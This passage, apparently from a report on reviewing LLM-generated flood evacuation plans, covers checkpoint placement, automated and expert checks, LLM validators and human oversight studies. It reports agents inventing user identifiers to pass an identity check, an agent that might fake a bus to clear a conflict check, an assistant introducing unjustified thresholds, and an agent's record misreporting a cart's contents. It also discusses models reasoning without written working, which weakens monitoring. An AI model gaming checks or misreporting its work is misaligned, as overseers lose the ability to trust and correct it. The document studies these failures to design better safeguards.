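Finally, Singh and Pawar planted every error at the first stage. An early gate could hardly lose.

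### Where errors enter

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 errors enter a three-stage planning process, 60 at stage one, 30 at stage two and 10 at stage three. A check catches 75 percent of errors from the current stage, 50 percent of those from one stage earlier and 10 percent of those from two stages earlier. These catch rates loosely follow the gate results, but the other numbers are invented.

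A single check after stage one catches 45 of the 60 errors present, but the finished plans still contain 55 errors because later stages add another 40. A single check after stage two catches 30 errors from stage one and 22.5 from stage two, leaving 47.5 in the finished plans. A single check after stage three catches 6 errors from stage one, 15 from stage two and 7.5 from stage three, leaving 71.5. With all three checks, 13 errors remain.

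A single checkpoint works best in the middle in this case, even though the check is better at catching recent errors than older ones. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change only where the errors enter.

| Errors entering at stages 1, 2 and 3 | Left after a check at stage 1 only | At stage 2 only | At stage 3 only | At all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 55 | **47.5** | 71.5 | 13 |
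| 80, 15, 5 | **40** | 48.75 | 80.75 | about 12 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 85 | 75 | **43** | about 20 |

With these catch rates, a check after stage one is better than a check after stage two only if stage one introduces more than three times as many errors as stage two. So an agent that copies facts well but assigns crews badly needs a later check than one that assigns crews well but copies facts badly.

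The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied give some support for placing more checkpoints early. More than half of the first mistakes fell in the first third of the run. Thirteen of the 95 runs went wrong during task setup, mostly because a manager agent passed its team a garbled version of the request or a different request altogether. The first checkpoint should therefore cover the agent's statement of the task as well as the facts. But 34 of the runs also contained a second, independent mistake that contributed to the failure, and one early check could easily have missed it.

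Another system had trouble at the intermediate checks. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes a planning process that combines an LLM with a digital twin. All 12 outputs that reached the format check passed it. In later checks, 13 of 27 cases failed on meaning, 2 of 9 in simulation and 3 of 7 on operating constraints. Only four of the 30 test records reached the final human review, and all four passed. An agency that tracked only the final review would see a 100% approval rate and miss that almost half of the cases checked for meaning had failed.

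An agency can estimate its own pattern of errors from exercises by recording where each error was introduced and where someone found it, though most logs will include only where it was found.

### Review minutes and the cost of delay

The example so far treats checks as free. Suppose now that each plan contains one error, spread over the stages as in the first row, and that the three reviews take 3, 8 and 15 minutes. An extra check is worth its time if

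r × H > m × D

where r is the reduction in the chance of releasing a wrong plan, H is the harm an uncaught error would do, m is the delay in minutes and D is the harm done by each minute of delay. Dividing by D expresses the harm of an error in minutes of delay, which is easier to think about than a number of lives.

| Check added | Minutes | Wrong plans per 100 | Worth it if an error does more harm than |
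|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 3 | 100 → 55 | 7 minutes of delay |
| After stage two | 8 | 55 → 25 | 27 minutes of delay |
| After stage three | 15 | 25 → 13 | 125 minutes of delay |

If an error would do as much harm as an hour's delay, the first two checks are worth the time they take, but the third is not. All three are probably worth it if an error would leave a street of people in the path of the floodwater.

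Review time can also reverse the earlier ranking. A single check after stage two catches 7.5 more errors per 100 than one after stage one, but takes five minutes longer. The later check is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than about 67 minutes of delay.

The delay from a checkpoint includes the time a plan spends waiting for a reviewer. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, model several automated jobs that have deadlines and share a few experts. In their model, advice can arrive too late to use, and an error from an early stage sends the job back further than a later one. In a simulation built on 177 software defects, selective use of experts raised the share of jobs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points compared with automated recovery. The 1.85 percent gain in net value was uncertain across software projects.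 In a regional flood, six agencies may want the same hydrologist, so a checkpoint that depends on that person can take longer than expected.

The delay can also come after approval. In the Texas floods of July 2025, a volunteer fire chief in Kerr County requested a public alert at 4:22 a.m. A sergeant approved it one minute later, but it didn't go out for another 40 minutes, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*, a former county official blamed the delays on waits for authorization. That may be true of other alerts, but most of the recorded delay for this one came after approval.

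During the Eaton Fire, one of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, incident command directed staff at about 3:00 a.m. to send evacuation messages, and they went out at 3:25, according to a summary of the independent review published by Los Angeles County. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts* recounts that issuing an evacuation order took 20 to 30 minutes, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the process involved several leadership roles across county departments. No planning agent was involved, but an agency that adds a checkpoint to a similar process should time the whole path from request to release, because removing twenty minutes of forwarding may more than make up for a ten-minute review.

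Checks can also save time, since an early correction leaves less to redo. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers placed the confirmation checks using a formula that adds up the expected time to check, find the error, correct it and redo the work. With these checks, participants finished 13.54 percent faster than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

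However, the mistakes the agents made in this study were planted. With a more accurate agent, the extra checks would save less time and might take more time than they save. The formula also assumes that once a person has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct. In an earlier trial with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks, so a person's confirmation is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

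### What deployed systems do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available evidence of actual practice, though it mostly covers office work. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, and analyzes the 86 survey responses that concerned systems in production or pilot use. The most common fields were finance, technology and corporate services.

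Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said fewer than 10 and 47 percent said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent rely on people to verify outputs. The interviews suggest that teams chose short runs to keep the agents reliable. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance.

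These teams often use a person as the final verifier. In one case, an agent recommends a fix for a computer failure and engineers carry it out. Some systems that serve outside customers also require approval at critical steps, which is close to a check before each irreversible action.

The figures are a reason for caution about letting an emergency agent run for fifty steps unattended, but they don't show that ten is safe. Small error rates add up quickly over ten steps, and a step count doesn't show whether the person looked at the extracted facts or only at the answer. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their own networks. The systems' users were not in an emergency such as a flood, and two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

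Two of the interviewed teams send only some of the agent's answers to experts. A second model scores the answers, and the experts receive those with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

### How much review two similar agents needed

When only low-confidence answers go to a human reviewer, the time saved depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) measured this for 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the study counted verdicts below a confidence threshold as sent to a human reviewer.

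The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts and h is the reviewer's success rate. No reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90 percent. They used half of the cases to set each threshold and the other half to test whether the arrangement met a target of 76 percent.

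| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. Among the verdicts accepted without review, about 84 percent of Sonnet's were right, compared with about 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

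Both figures are higher than the minimum review needed to reach 76 percent. Sending a random fifth of the cases to a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time would get either agent there on average. But Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds to reach 81 percent on the first half of the cases, and required the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound to exceed 76 percent on the second half. Reaching 81 percent with random selection would require reviewing about 48 percent of cases, so selecting cases by the agent's confidence reduced review by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet and 8 or 9 for GPT-5.4.

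The difference in review rates between any two agents depends partly on where their confidence thresholds happen to fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was correct, but Qwen needed review on 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax on 33.9 percent. Qwen gave too few distinct confidence levels near the target, so its nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than necessary.

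An emergency service shouldn't adopt the 76 percent target, because one plan in four could be wrong. With a reviewer who succeeds 90 percent of the time, no threshold in this test could have raised reliability above 90 percent. The service also shouldn't rely on a confidence score to release plans unread, even if they look low-risk. It could reasonably use the score to decide which parts of a plan get a second reader, after testing the score on its own incidents. The last row of the table is the most useful for that purpose because it turns a claim about the agent into a requirement for the reviewers, though whether real reviewers meet that requirement would have to be measured.

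### A placement rule

Severity and reversibility determine H in the inequality above, and the time available limits m. An agency can apply it in this order:

1. List the actions that could kill or seriously injure someone and that nobody can undo in time. Put a check immediately before each one, by a person who has current readings and can stop it.
2. Trace each of those actions back to the facts it depends on, and check these facts against their original sources before the agent plans with them.
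3. Keep the review before release. Spend any remaining time on the check that prevents the most harm per minute, and stop when the next check would cost more in delay than it saves.
4. If a check can't finish before the action loses its value, shorten it to the one fact that would change the decision. Start the reversible actions while it runs.

The flood plan would then get quite uneven treatment.

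| Action | If it is wrong | Time available | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill sandbags at the pump station | Wasted work, easily reversed | Hours | Release review only |
| Send buses to a staging area | Buses in the wrong place for half an hour | Minutes | Release them now and check the route while they drive |
| Tell residents north of Mill Road to stay at home | Deaths, and no way out once the road floods | Two hours | Facts, trigger level, release, and again before the message goes out |
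| Order an evacuation as water reaches the first houses | Deaths if the boundary is too small, disruption if it is too large | Minutes | River level and boundary only, by one person with authority to send |

During a flood, a stay-at-home message and an evacuation order depend on the same river level, but a mistake in each does different harm. If a reviewer has only two minutes, an evacuation boundary that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow, unless the escape route is dangerous. The agency should decide before the flood which error it prefers and who may act on that preference, including at night.

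The harm from delay seldom grows at a steady rate, although the inequality assumes that it does. Waiting may do almost no harm until the water reaches the only bridge, and then leave people with no way out. For actions like these, the agency should set the review deadline by subtracting the time that buses and messages need from the time the bridge closes. If the reviewer hasn't finished by then, the agency has to follow a decision made in advance, which is to send the wider evacuation order and withhold the stay-at-home message.

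## How to check a generated plan

At each checkpoint, running a program over the plan first takes seconds and saves time, because the expert then only has to judge what the program can't. A small constructed example shows which checks go to the program and which go to the expert.

At 16:00, an agent drafts a plan to evacuate part of a riverside town. The incident report gives the river level as 3.8 metres. Under the town's flood procedure, people in Zone A (the streets beside the river) have to leave now, and people in Zone B (the streets behind them) have to leave once the river reaches 4.5 metres.

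| Task | Action | Responsible | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the area: river at 3.8 m, so Zone A only | Flood desk | River gauge | 16:00–16:05 |
| 2 | Send the evacuation message to Zone A | Duty officer | Alert system | 16:05–16:15 |
| 3 | Inspect the bridge; if it is safe, send the buses across | Highways crew | Truck 1 | 16:05–16:25 |
| 4 | Open the school and the sports hall as shelters | Shelter team | Both buildings | 16:05–16:30 |
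| 5 | Drive residents from the north stop to the school | Bus company | Buses 1 and 2 | 16:30–17:30 |
| 6 | Drive residents from the south stop to the sports hall | Bus company | Buses 2 and 3 | 16:45–17:45 |

The plan contains four errors. The gauge reading dates from 13:00, and the river has since risen to 4.6 metres. Bus 2 is assigned two jobs at the same time. Zone A includes a care home with 40 residents, many of whom can't board an ordinary bus, and no task covers it. The buses have no instructions if the bridge is unsafe.

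### What a program can check

The program needs the plan as data, with a separate field for each item, because it can't reliably test prose. It can then apply seven checks.

| Check | Rule | Flood plan |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Every task has an action, a responsible party, resources and times | Pass |
| Permitted tools | Every tool, vehicle and building is on the agency's current list | Pass |
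| Units | Values that the plan compares use the same unit and starting point | Pass |
| Dependencies | No task waits for itself, directly or through other tasks | Pass |
| Resources | No vehicle, crew or building has two tasks at the same time | Fail: Bus 2 |
| Deadlines | Every task can finish on time after the tasks it depends on | Pass |
| Branches | Every possible answer leads to a task or a stated end | Fail: unsafe bridge |

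If the agent runs software tools, the second check should also cover which tools may take which outputs as input. Chen and colleagues drew up 81 permitted connections of this kind for DisasterBench. The units check has to include the zero point of each measurement, because two river levels can both be in metres while one is measured from the gauge's zero mark and the other from sea level.

To find a loop, the program removes every task that isn't waiting for another one, then repeats this with the remaining tasks. If some tasks can't be removed, the plan contains a loop. For example, the buses might be waiting for the shelter to open while the shelter team is waiting for a bus to take it there.

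Two tasks overlap if each starts before the other ends. Task 5 runs from 16:30 to 17:30 and task 6 from 16:45 to 17:45, so they overlap and Bus 2 cannot do both. A more careful check also allows for the driving time between the two tasks.

To check deadlines, the program calculates when each task will finish by adding its duration to the latest finish time among the tasks it depends on. The first buses depend on the message, the bridge inspection and the shelters. The shelters are ready last, at 16:30. The buses can still leave on time, but if a shelter team runs five minutes late, so will the buses. The program could usefully report this lack of slack as well as the pass.

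The branch check should also cover gaps between conditions. A tree with one branch for "below 4.5 metres" and another for "above 4.5 metres" has no instruction for a reading of exactly 4.5.

Simple checks like these find real faults. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews AgentProof, a program that examines the layout of agent workflows. It found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows, and 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. It took less than a second on layouts with up to 5,000 nodes. The sample is small and none of the workflows involved emergency planning, but the checks are so quick that an agency has little reason to leave them out.

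When a plan fails a check, the program can return it to the agent with the reason, but the agent may then make the plan pass without fixing the underlying problem. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with two open-weight models in which agents made up user identifiers when they couldn't get past an identity check. A planning agent could similarly replace the second "Bus 2" with a "Bus 4" that doesn't exist, so the program should check vehicles against the depot's own list, not one the agent supplies.

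### Writing a rule that a program can test

Some rules concern the order of events, such as "no bus crosses the bridge until the crew has reported it safe". Engineers often write these in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which moments. A first attempt at the bridge rule might be

(¬ bus crosses) U (crew reports bridge safe)

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A model checker, which is a program that explores every course a plan could take, can then look for one that breaks the rule.

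This version has a fault. In standard temporal logic, U also requires the second event to happen at some point. If the bridge is unsafe, the crew never reports it safe, and the checker rejects even a good plan that sends the buses by another road. The corrected rule allows for that case:

((¬ bus crosses) U (crew reports bridge safe)) or G(¬ bus crosses)

where G means "at every moment". Few emergency managers would spot the difference in the notation, although any of them could say that a detour is acceptable.

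An LLM can translate a rule from ordinary language into a formula, but the translation needs checking too. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates rules for everyday plans such as holidays and weddings. One user's rule required at least one snack for the cook while cooking. The correct formula was F(cooking active and snack given), where F means "at some moment". The model wrote F(snack given), so a plan that gave the cook a snack the day before would pass.

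Lee and colleagues report 83 percent accuracy for these translations. This figure is the average similarity between the model's text and a human's over 36 rules, not the share of rules that were right. Many of the differences were harmless or easy to fix, such as a slightly wrong name for an action. But omitting a "not" reverses a rule's meaning while changing only one character.

Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested whether planning problems GPT-4o wrote in a formal language had the intended meaning. Of the problems, 96.1 percent were well formed, but only 24.8 percent matched the intended problem. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably do much better. The gap still matters for a reviewer because a program can detect a badly formed rule, but if a rule is well formed and has the wrong meaning, the program reports "no violations found", which is falsely reassuring.

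Someone who knows the intended rule therefore has to approve the translation. U-Define converts the formula back into ordinary language, and the user accepts or deletes it. *As You Wish* (2026), on planning robot missions for farms, describes a method that may suit emergency managers better. The approver, a person or another program, judges example runs before the model checker tests the mission against the formula. A commander who saw the first bridge rule reject a sensible detour would know at once that the rule was wrong.

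A program can also check a plan by simulating it, as the checker in *LexiCon* (2025) does. The checker starts from a description of the situation and applies one action at a time. Each action has preconditions (the school must be open before a bus unloads there) and effects (the passengers are now at the school). The checker rejects the plan if a precondition fails or an action breaks a rule. After the last action, it tests whether the plan has reached its goal. If the goal is that nobody remains in Zone A, the simulation will detect that the plan omits the care home, but only if the description includes the care home.

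The program may also test a slightly different plan from the one that crews receive. When an action has the wrong format, the LexiCon checker substitutes the permitted action with the closest spelling. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a flood, a program might approve closing East Street while the crew's copy lists West Street. U-Define has a related weakness because an LLM translates the plan itself before the model checker tests it. An agency can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program produce the crews' copy from the same data that the checker tested.

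Formal verification can prove that a plan as written never breaks a given rule on any path in the model, which is stronger than testing a few scenarios. It can't establish that the rule is right, that the river is at 3.8 metres, or that the bus drivers will turn up. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems also handle only plans of 5 to 30 actions, which is enough for the flood plan but not for a regional evacuation.

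### Questions for an expert

The expert should check the facts first, because a wrong one can make the rest of the review pointless. In this case, the expert should phone the flood desk or open the gauge's own page rather than reread the incident report. The river rose 0.8 metres in three hours. At the same rate, it will reach about 5.1 metres by 17:45, when the last bus is due to finish, so the expert has to judge the routes and shelters against that level as well as the current one. Some facts will never be in the agent's data. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) gives the example of an operator who rejects a drone plan because of a sudden gust of wind. The system then treats the operator's correction as a constraint on the next plan.

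The reviewer then checks the trigger conditions, such as whether 4.5 metres is the right level for Zone B and leaves enough time to move people before the water arrives. A trigger that was right for last year's flood may be too high if a new embankment sends more water towards the town.

Omissions are hard to find by reading the plan alone, since every task it does include may be fine. The reviewer should check the plan against a separate list of places and people in the area, such as care homes, schools, campsites and residents who rely on powered medical equipment.

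The reviewer can test the plan's assumptions by changing one at a time and asking what the crews would do if, for example, the bridge were closed, the school lost power or only one bus had a driver. The plan should at least name someone to call in the likely and dangerous cases, but it doesn't need a full contingency plan for every case.

The reviewer also has to ask who the plan could harm, including people it is meant to help. Moving frail care-home residents is risky, and an upper floor may be safer for some of them if the building can withstand the flood and keep its power. Drivers could get stuck on the far side of the bridge. Some residents won't receive a phone alert or won't understand the language it is written in.

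Finally, a program can confirm that every task has a responsible party, but not that the party can do the job. The duty officer may need a senior official's permission to order an evacuation. The bus company may have three buses but only two drivers on shift. A reviewer can confirm each party's authority and resources by phoning them, which also lets them know that the plan exists.

| Error | Check that finds it | Why it is easy to miss |
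|---|---|---|
| Outdated river level | Expert compares the plan with the gauge | 3.8 m is a plausible value in the right unit |
| Bus 2 assigned twice | Program tests for overlapping tasks | Each task looks fine on its own |
| Care home omitted | Expert compares the plan with a local register | Nothing in the plan refers to it |
| No exit if the bridge is unsafe | Program tests every branch | The likely branch works |

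The agency can move these boundaries by adding data and rules. If every reading has a timestamp, a program can reject any river level more than 30 minutes old, although someone still has to get a new reading. After this flood, the agency could also add a rule that every registered care home in the evacuation area must appear in a transport task with suitable vehicles. The program would then catch the next omission of this kind, if the register is up to date.

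The evacuation area has to be corrected before anyone looks for a replacement for Bus 2. With the river at 4.6 metres, Zone B also has to be evacuated, which changes the message, the number of buses and perhaps the choice of shelters. The program then has to run again on the corrected plan, because people can also double-book a bus when they make corrections.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

The 4.5-metre trigger came from the town's own procedure. An agent without such a procedure may invent a rule that can look just as official. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025, *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*) saw this happen when they asked Perplexity AI, a search assistant built on several LLMs, to help a research team decide whether to apply for a grant.

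The assistant wrote 20 sensible yes-or-no questions and sorted them into seven groups. At first, a single "no" to a group's summary question blocked everything below it. When Kovalerchuk and Fegley objected that this was too rigid, the assistant introduced two thresholds without justifying either. One group of three questions would pass if at least two answers were yes, and the team should apply if at least six of the seven groups passed.

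When asked how to make sure that a group's answer was accurate, the assistant offered three rules. The first was a simple majority. The second gave the first question half the weight and the other two a quarter each, with a pass mark of one half. The third required a yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. The assistant tried all three rules on a single example and got the same answer each time, so the example doesn't show how they differ. The table applies them to an invented evacuation decision.

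| River above its trigger level | A road has flooded | Residents are calling for help | Two out of three | Weighted | First question decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Evacuate | Evacuate | Evacuate |
| Yes | No | No | Wait | Evacuate | Wait |
| No | Yes | Yes | Evacuate | Evacuate | Wait |

The first row matches the pattern the assistant tested. The other two rows are the only ones of the eight possible combinations where the rules disagree. Under "two out of three", residents stay at home with the river above its trigger level until a road floods or people start calling for help, by which time the buses may not get through.

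Counting answers can also miss what an expert cares about. In a worked example from Kovalerchuk and Fegley's paper, an expert judges four combinations of the seven summary answers, and the six-out-of-seven rule gets three of them wrong. It accepts a project that fails only on its fit with the grant, which the expert considers essential, and rejects two projects with four or five yeses that the expert would pursue.

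A rule can agree with the expert in almost every case and still fail in the cases that matter. Kovalerchuk and Fegley compared invented rules over all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 answers. A moderately strict rule disagreed with a more lenient one on only 0.76 percent of the combinations, but it missed 97.3 percent of those the lenient rule would approve. If approval meant evacuation, the stricter rule would miss nearly all the evacuations approved by the lenient rule, despite agreeing with it on over 99 percent of combinations. The calculation treats every combination as equally likely, which isn't true of real incidents, so the exact percentages mean little outside the example.

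They propose getting the rule from an expert beforehand with as few questions as possible. If the expert accepts one combination, any combination that is at least as good on every question must also be acceptable, and the reverse holds for rejections. In the worked example, four judgments settled 83 of the 128 combinations. An agency could ask its hydrologist about triggers in the same way, but it would need some care because the method assumes that more of a factor always favors the same decision. A rising river strengthens the case for evacuation only until the escape road floods, after which it may be safer to stay upstairs.

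The assistant used models that are now old, and one built on current models might ask the team for its priorities first. Either way, the reviewer checks the plan by asking where each number in a condition came from. A program can enforce part of this check by requiring a source for every threshold. If the only source is the agent, the number is a suggestion, and the commander has to adopt or replace it.

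### Evidence for each claim

The agent should attach several things, including a source, to any claim that affects an action. The record for task 1 might look like this.

| Item | Entry for "Zone A only" |
|---|---|
| Source | Bridge gauge for the level; town flood procedure for the trigger |
| Time | Reading taken at 13:00, plan drafted at 16:00 |
| Tool | River-data query |
| Inputs | Gauge number and a request for the last stored reading |
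| Uncertainty | Within 0.1 m at 13:00; unknown since then, river rising |

With this record beside the task, a reviewer can see in seconds that the level is three hours old. The number alone would look plausible. Angelidis and colleagues write that "a human can only check what is shown" and recommend similar records for satellite analysis, including the image's identifier and date, the tool's settings and the intermediate maps.

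They also propose a measure called evidence validity, the share of claims that can be reproduced, within the service's tolerance, by rerunning the cited steps. This would expose an invented source or a miscopied result, but not the outdated river level, because the 13:00 reading is 3.8 metres every time. The reviewer should also run the query with fresh data, which would return 4.6 metres.

The uncertainty in a measurement has to carry through to the decision. Suppose the gauge reads 4.4 metres, give or take 0.2. The true level could be on either side of the 4.5-metre trigger, so the result should be "Zone A, and possibly Zone B", and a commander may choose to evacuate both. If the agent passes on only the 4.4, the commander can't tell that Zone B was a close call. For flood maps, Angelidis and colleagues suggest a statistical method that marks every pixel that may be under water. The plan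 can then give a range for the number of people at risk instead of a single figure. The method's guarantee holds on average over many cases, so the map for a particular flood can still be wrong.

### A second LLM as validator

Many systems have another LLM check the plan. In *GRASP* (2026), for example, an LLM scores each candidate plan from 0 to 100 in a separate context, and the system chooses the highest-scoring plan. The separate context prevents one plan's text from influencing another's score, but it doesn't make the LLM an "unbiased discriminator", as *GRASP* calls it. Lee and colleagues list known biases of LLM judges, whose scores can depend on the order, appearance or length of what they read.

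The more serious problem is that the two models may make the same mistakes. They were often trained on similar text, and they usually receive the same incident report. EvoTaskTree's validators run on the same model as the agents they check. In the flood plan, a second LLM with only the plan and the report could find the double-booked bus and the missing branch, since both are visible in the text. It couldn't detect that the river had risen, and it would probably miss the care home unless the report mentioned it.

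The evidence on LLM validators is mixed. In the most favorable result that Dantas and colleagues cite, LLM validators found up to 90 percent of the errors in plans without raising false alarms, but their review rates that study as having a high risk of bias. Dantas and colleagues also warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can justify the plan when asked to review it. Angelidis and colleagues describe LLM judges that agreed with people on 88 to 96 percent of 50 test tasks. Another judge they describe scored a model too low, finding that it handled 55 percent of unanswerable questions correctly when a manual check put the figure at about 80 percent.

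The second LLM would be a better validator with access to the live gauge and the care-home register. The agency can also give it a narrow task, such as listing every place in Zone A that has no transport. It makes sense to let the validator raise objections but not approve the plan, because a false objection wastes a few minutes, while a false approval may leave people in the flood. An agency can estimate how much the validator helps by planting known errors in old plans and counting how many it finds.

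### What the agent's explanation leaves out

Agents often explain their choices, and a reviewer should read the explanation, mainly for claims to check. For example, the reviewer can check "Zone A only, because the river is below 4.5 metres" against the river gauge. But the explanation isn't a full record of how the model reached its answer.

In the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, with no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take at most 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*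 (2026) links this ability to better base models, so the ability will probably keep growing.

These results show that a model can do a lot of work that never appears in its text. A short, sensible explanation may therefore leave out the deciding factor, such as a habit of choosing the smaller area when buses are scarce. But the results come from mathematics problems, which are very different from evacuation plans, and they don't show that planning agents conceal their reasons.

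A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the input it cites. If the stated reason for choosing Zone A is the river level, the reviewer can run the agent again with the level set to 4.6 metres and everything else unchanged. If the new plan still covers only Zone A, the river level didn't decide the area. If the new plan includes Zone B, the explanation has some support, but only on that point.

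## How well people catch errors in agents' plans

Every check in the previous section depends on the reviewer noticing errors. Researchers have measured how often people do this, mostly in web searches, bookings and short programs rather than emergency plans. Participants commonly missed at least half of the errors, and many were confident in the work they had approved.

### Editing a plan and supervising its steps

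In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to work with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, then turned each step into one simulated action, such as a currency exchange. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could only edit the plan before it ran, another could only approve, correct or replace each action as it came up, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

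The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the actions produced the result that the task called for.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plans, average | Correct result, no involvement | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
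| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The average results don't differ significantly, because involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so without an edit it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants could fix the plan by splitting the step, but only about one in eight got the right result. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the actions could override that choice, and their success rate was about 23 percent instead of 6 percent.

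Editing did the most damage on the alarm task, where the plan was already perfect and any edit that mattered made it worse. Participants also deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added and split steps combined. Someone who removes a step because it looks redundant can easily remove a time or date that the agent needs.

Being able to edit plans didn't help people judge which ones to trust. In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they thought each plan would lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one, and all four groups scored 50 or 51 percent. Participants who couldn't edit saw three perfect plans and three flawed ones, so trusting every plan would also have scored 50 percent. Many came close to doing that, since 79 to 97 percent of them trusted each flawed plan. The plans were tidy and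 covered most of the request, and being allowed to change a plan gives no new information about whether it is right. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the actions took more effort. People who edited plans were less confident in them but did not judge them any better.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current agent would probably handle both currency exchanges, so the success rates are of little use for emergency planning. The misplaced trust may well persist, though, because newer models write more convincing plans. Emergency staff know far more about floods than these participants knew about the agent's tools, which should help them. But they also have less time, and the information they need to spot an error may not be on the screen. The study can't show whether people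 are more careful when the stakes are high, because the three riskiest tasks were also the three with flawed plans.

The damage to good plans is the more practical warning for a commander, and it is another reason to rerun the program's checks after every human edit.

### Reading a record of the agent's actions

Some agents record each action, with screenshots, so that a person can check the work afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested such records in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

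In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In a pizza order, the participant believed a record that listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart held only two. An agent that estimates the number of residents in a care home could mislead a planner in the same way.

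The second study compared three formats for summarizing an agent's finished work. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a flowchart can show that an agent consulted the river gauge without showing whether it copied the number correctly.

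For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each item. Every participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
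| Confidence when they approved a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The last two rows, calculated from the published averages, show where the small gain in accuracy came from. With the new interface, participants made two more correct judgments out of 48, both because they rejected fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but did so faster and felt more confident about the ones they missed. The size of the confidence effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

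The green check marks may have contributed to people missing errors. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface still showed a check mark. An emergency service should show a check mark only when an independent program or person has confirmed that the requirement is met.

### Silent mistakes in code

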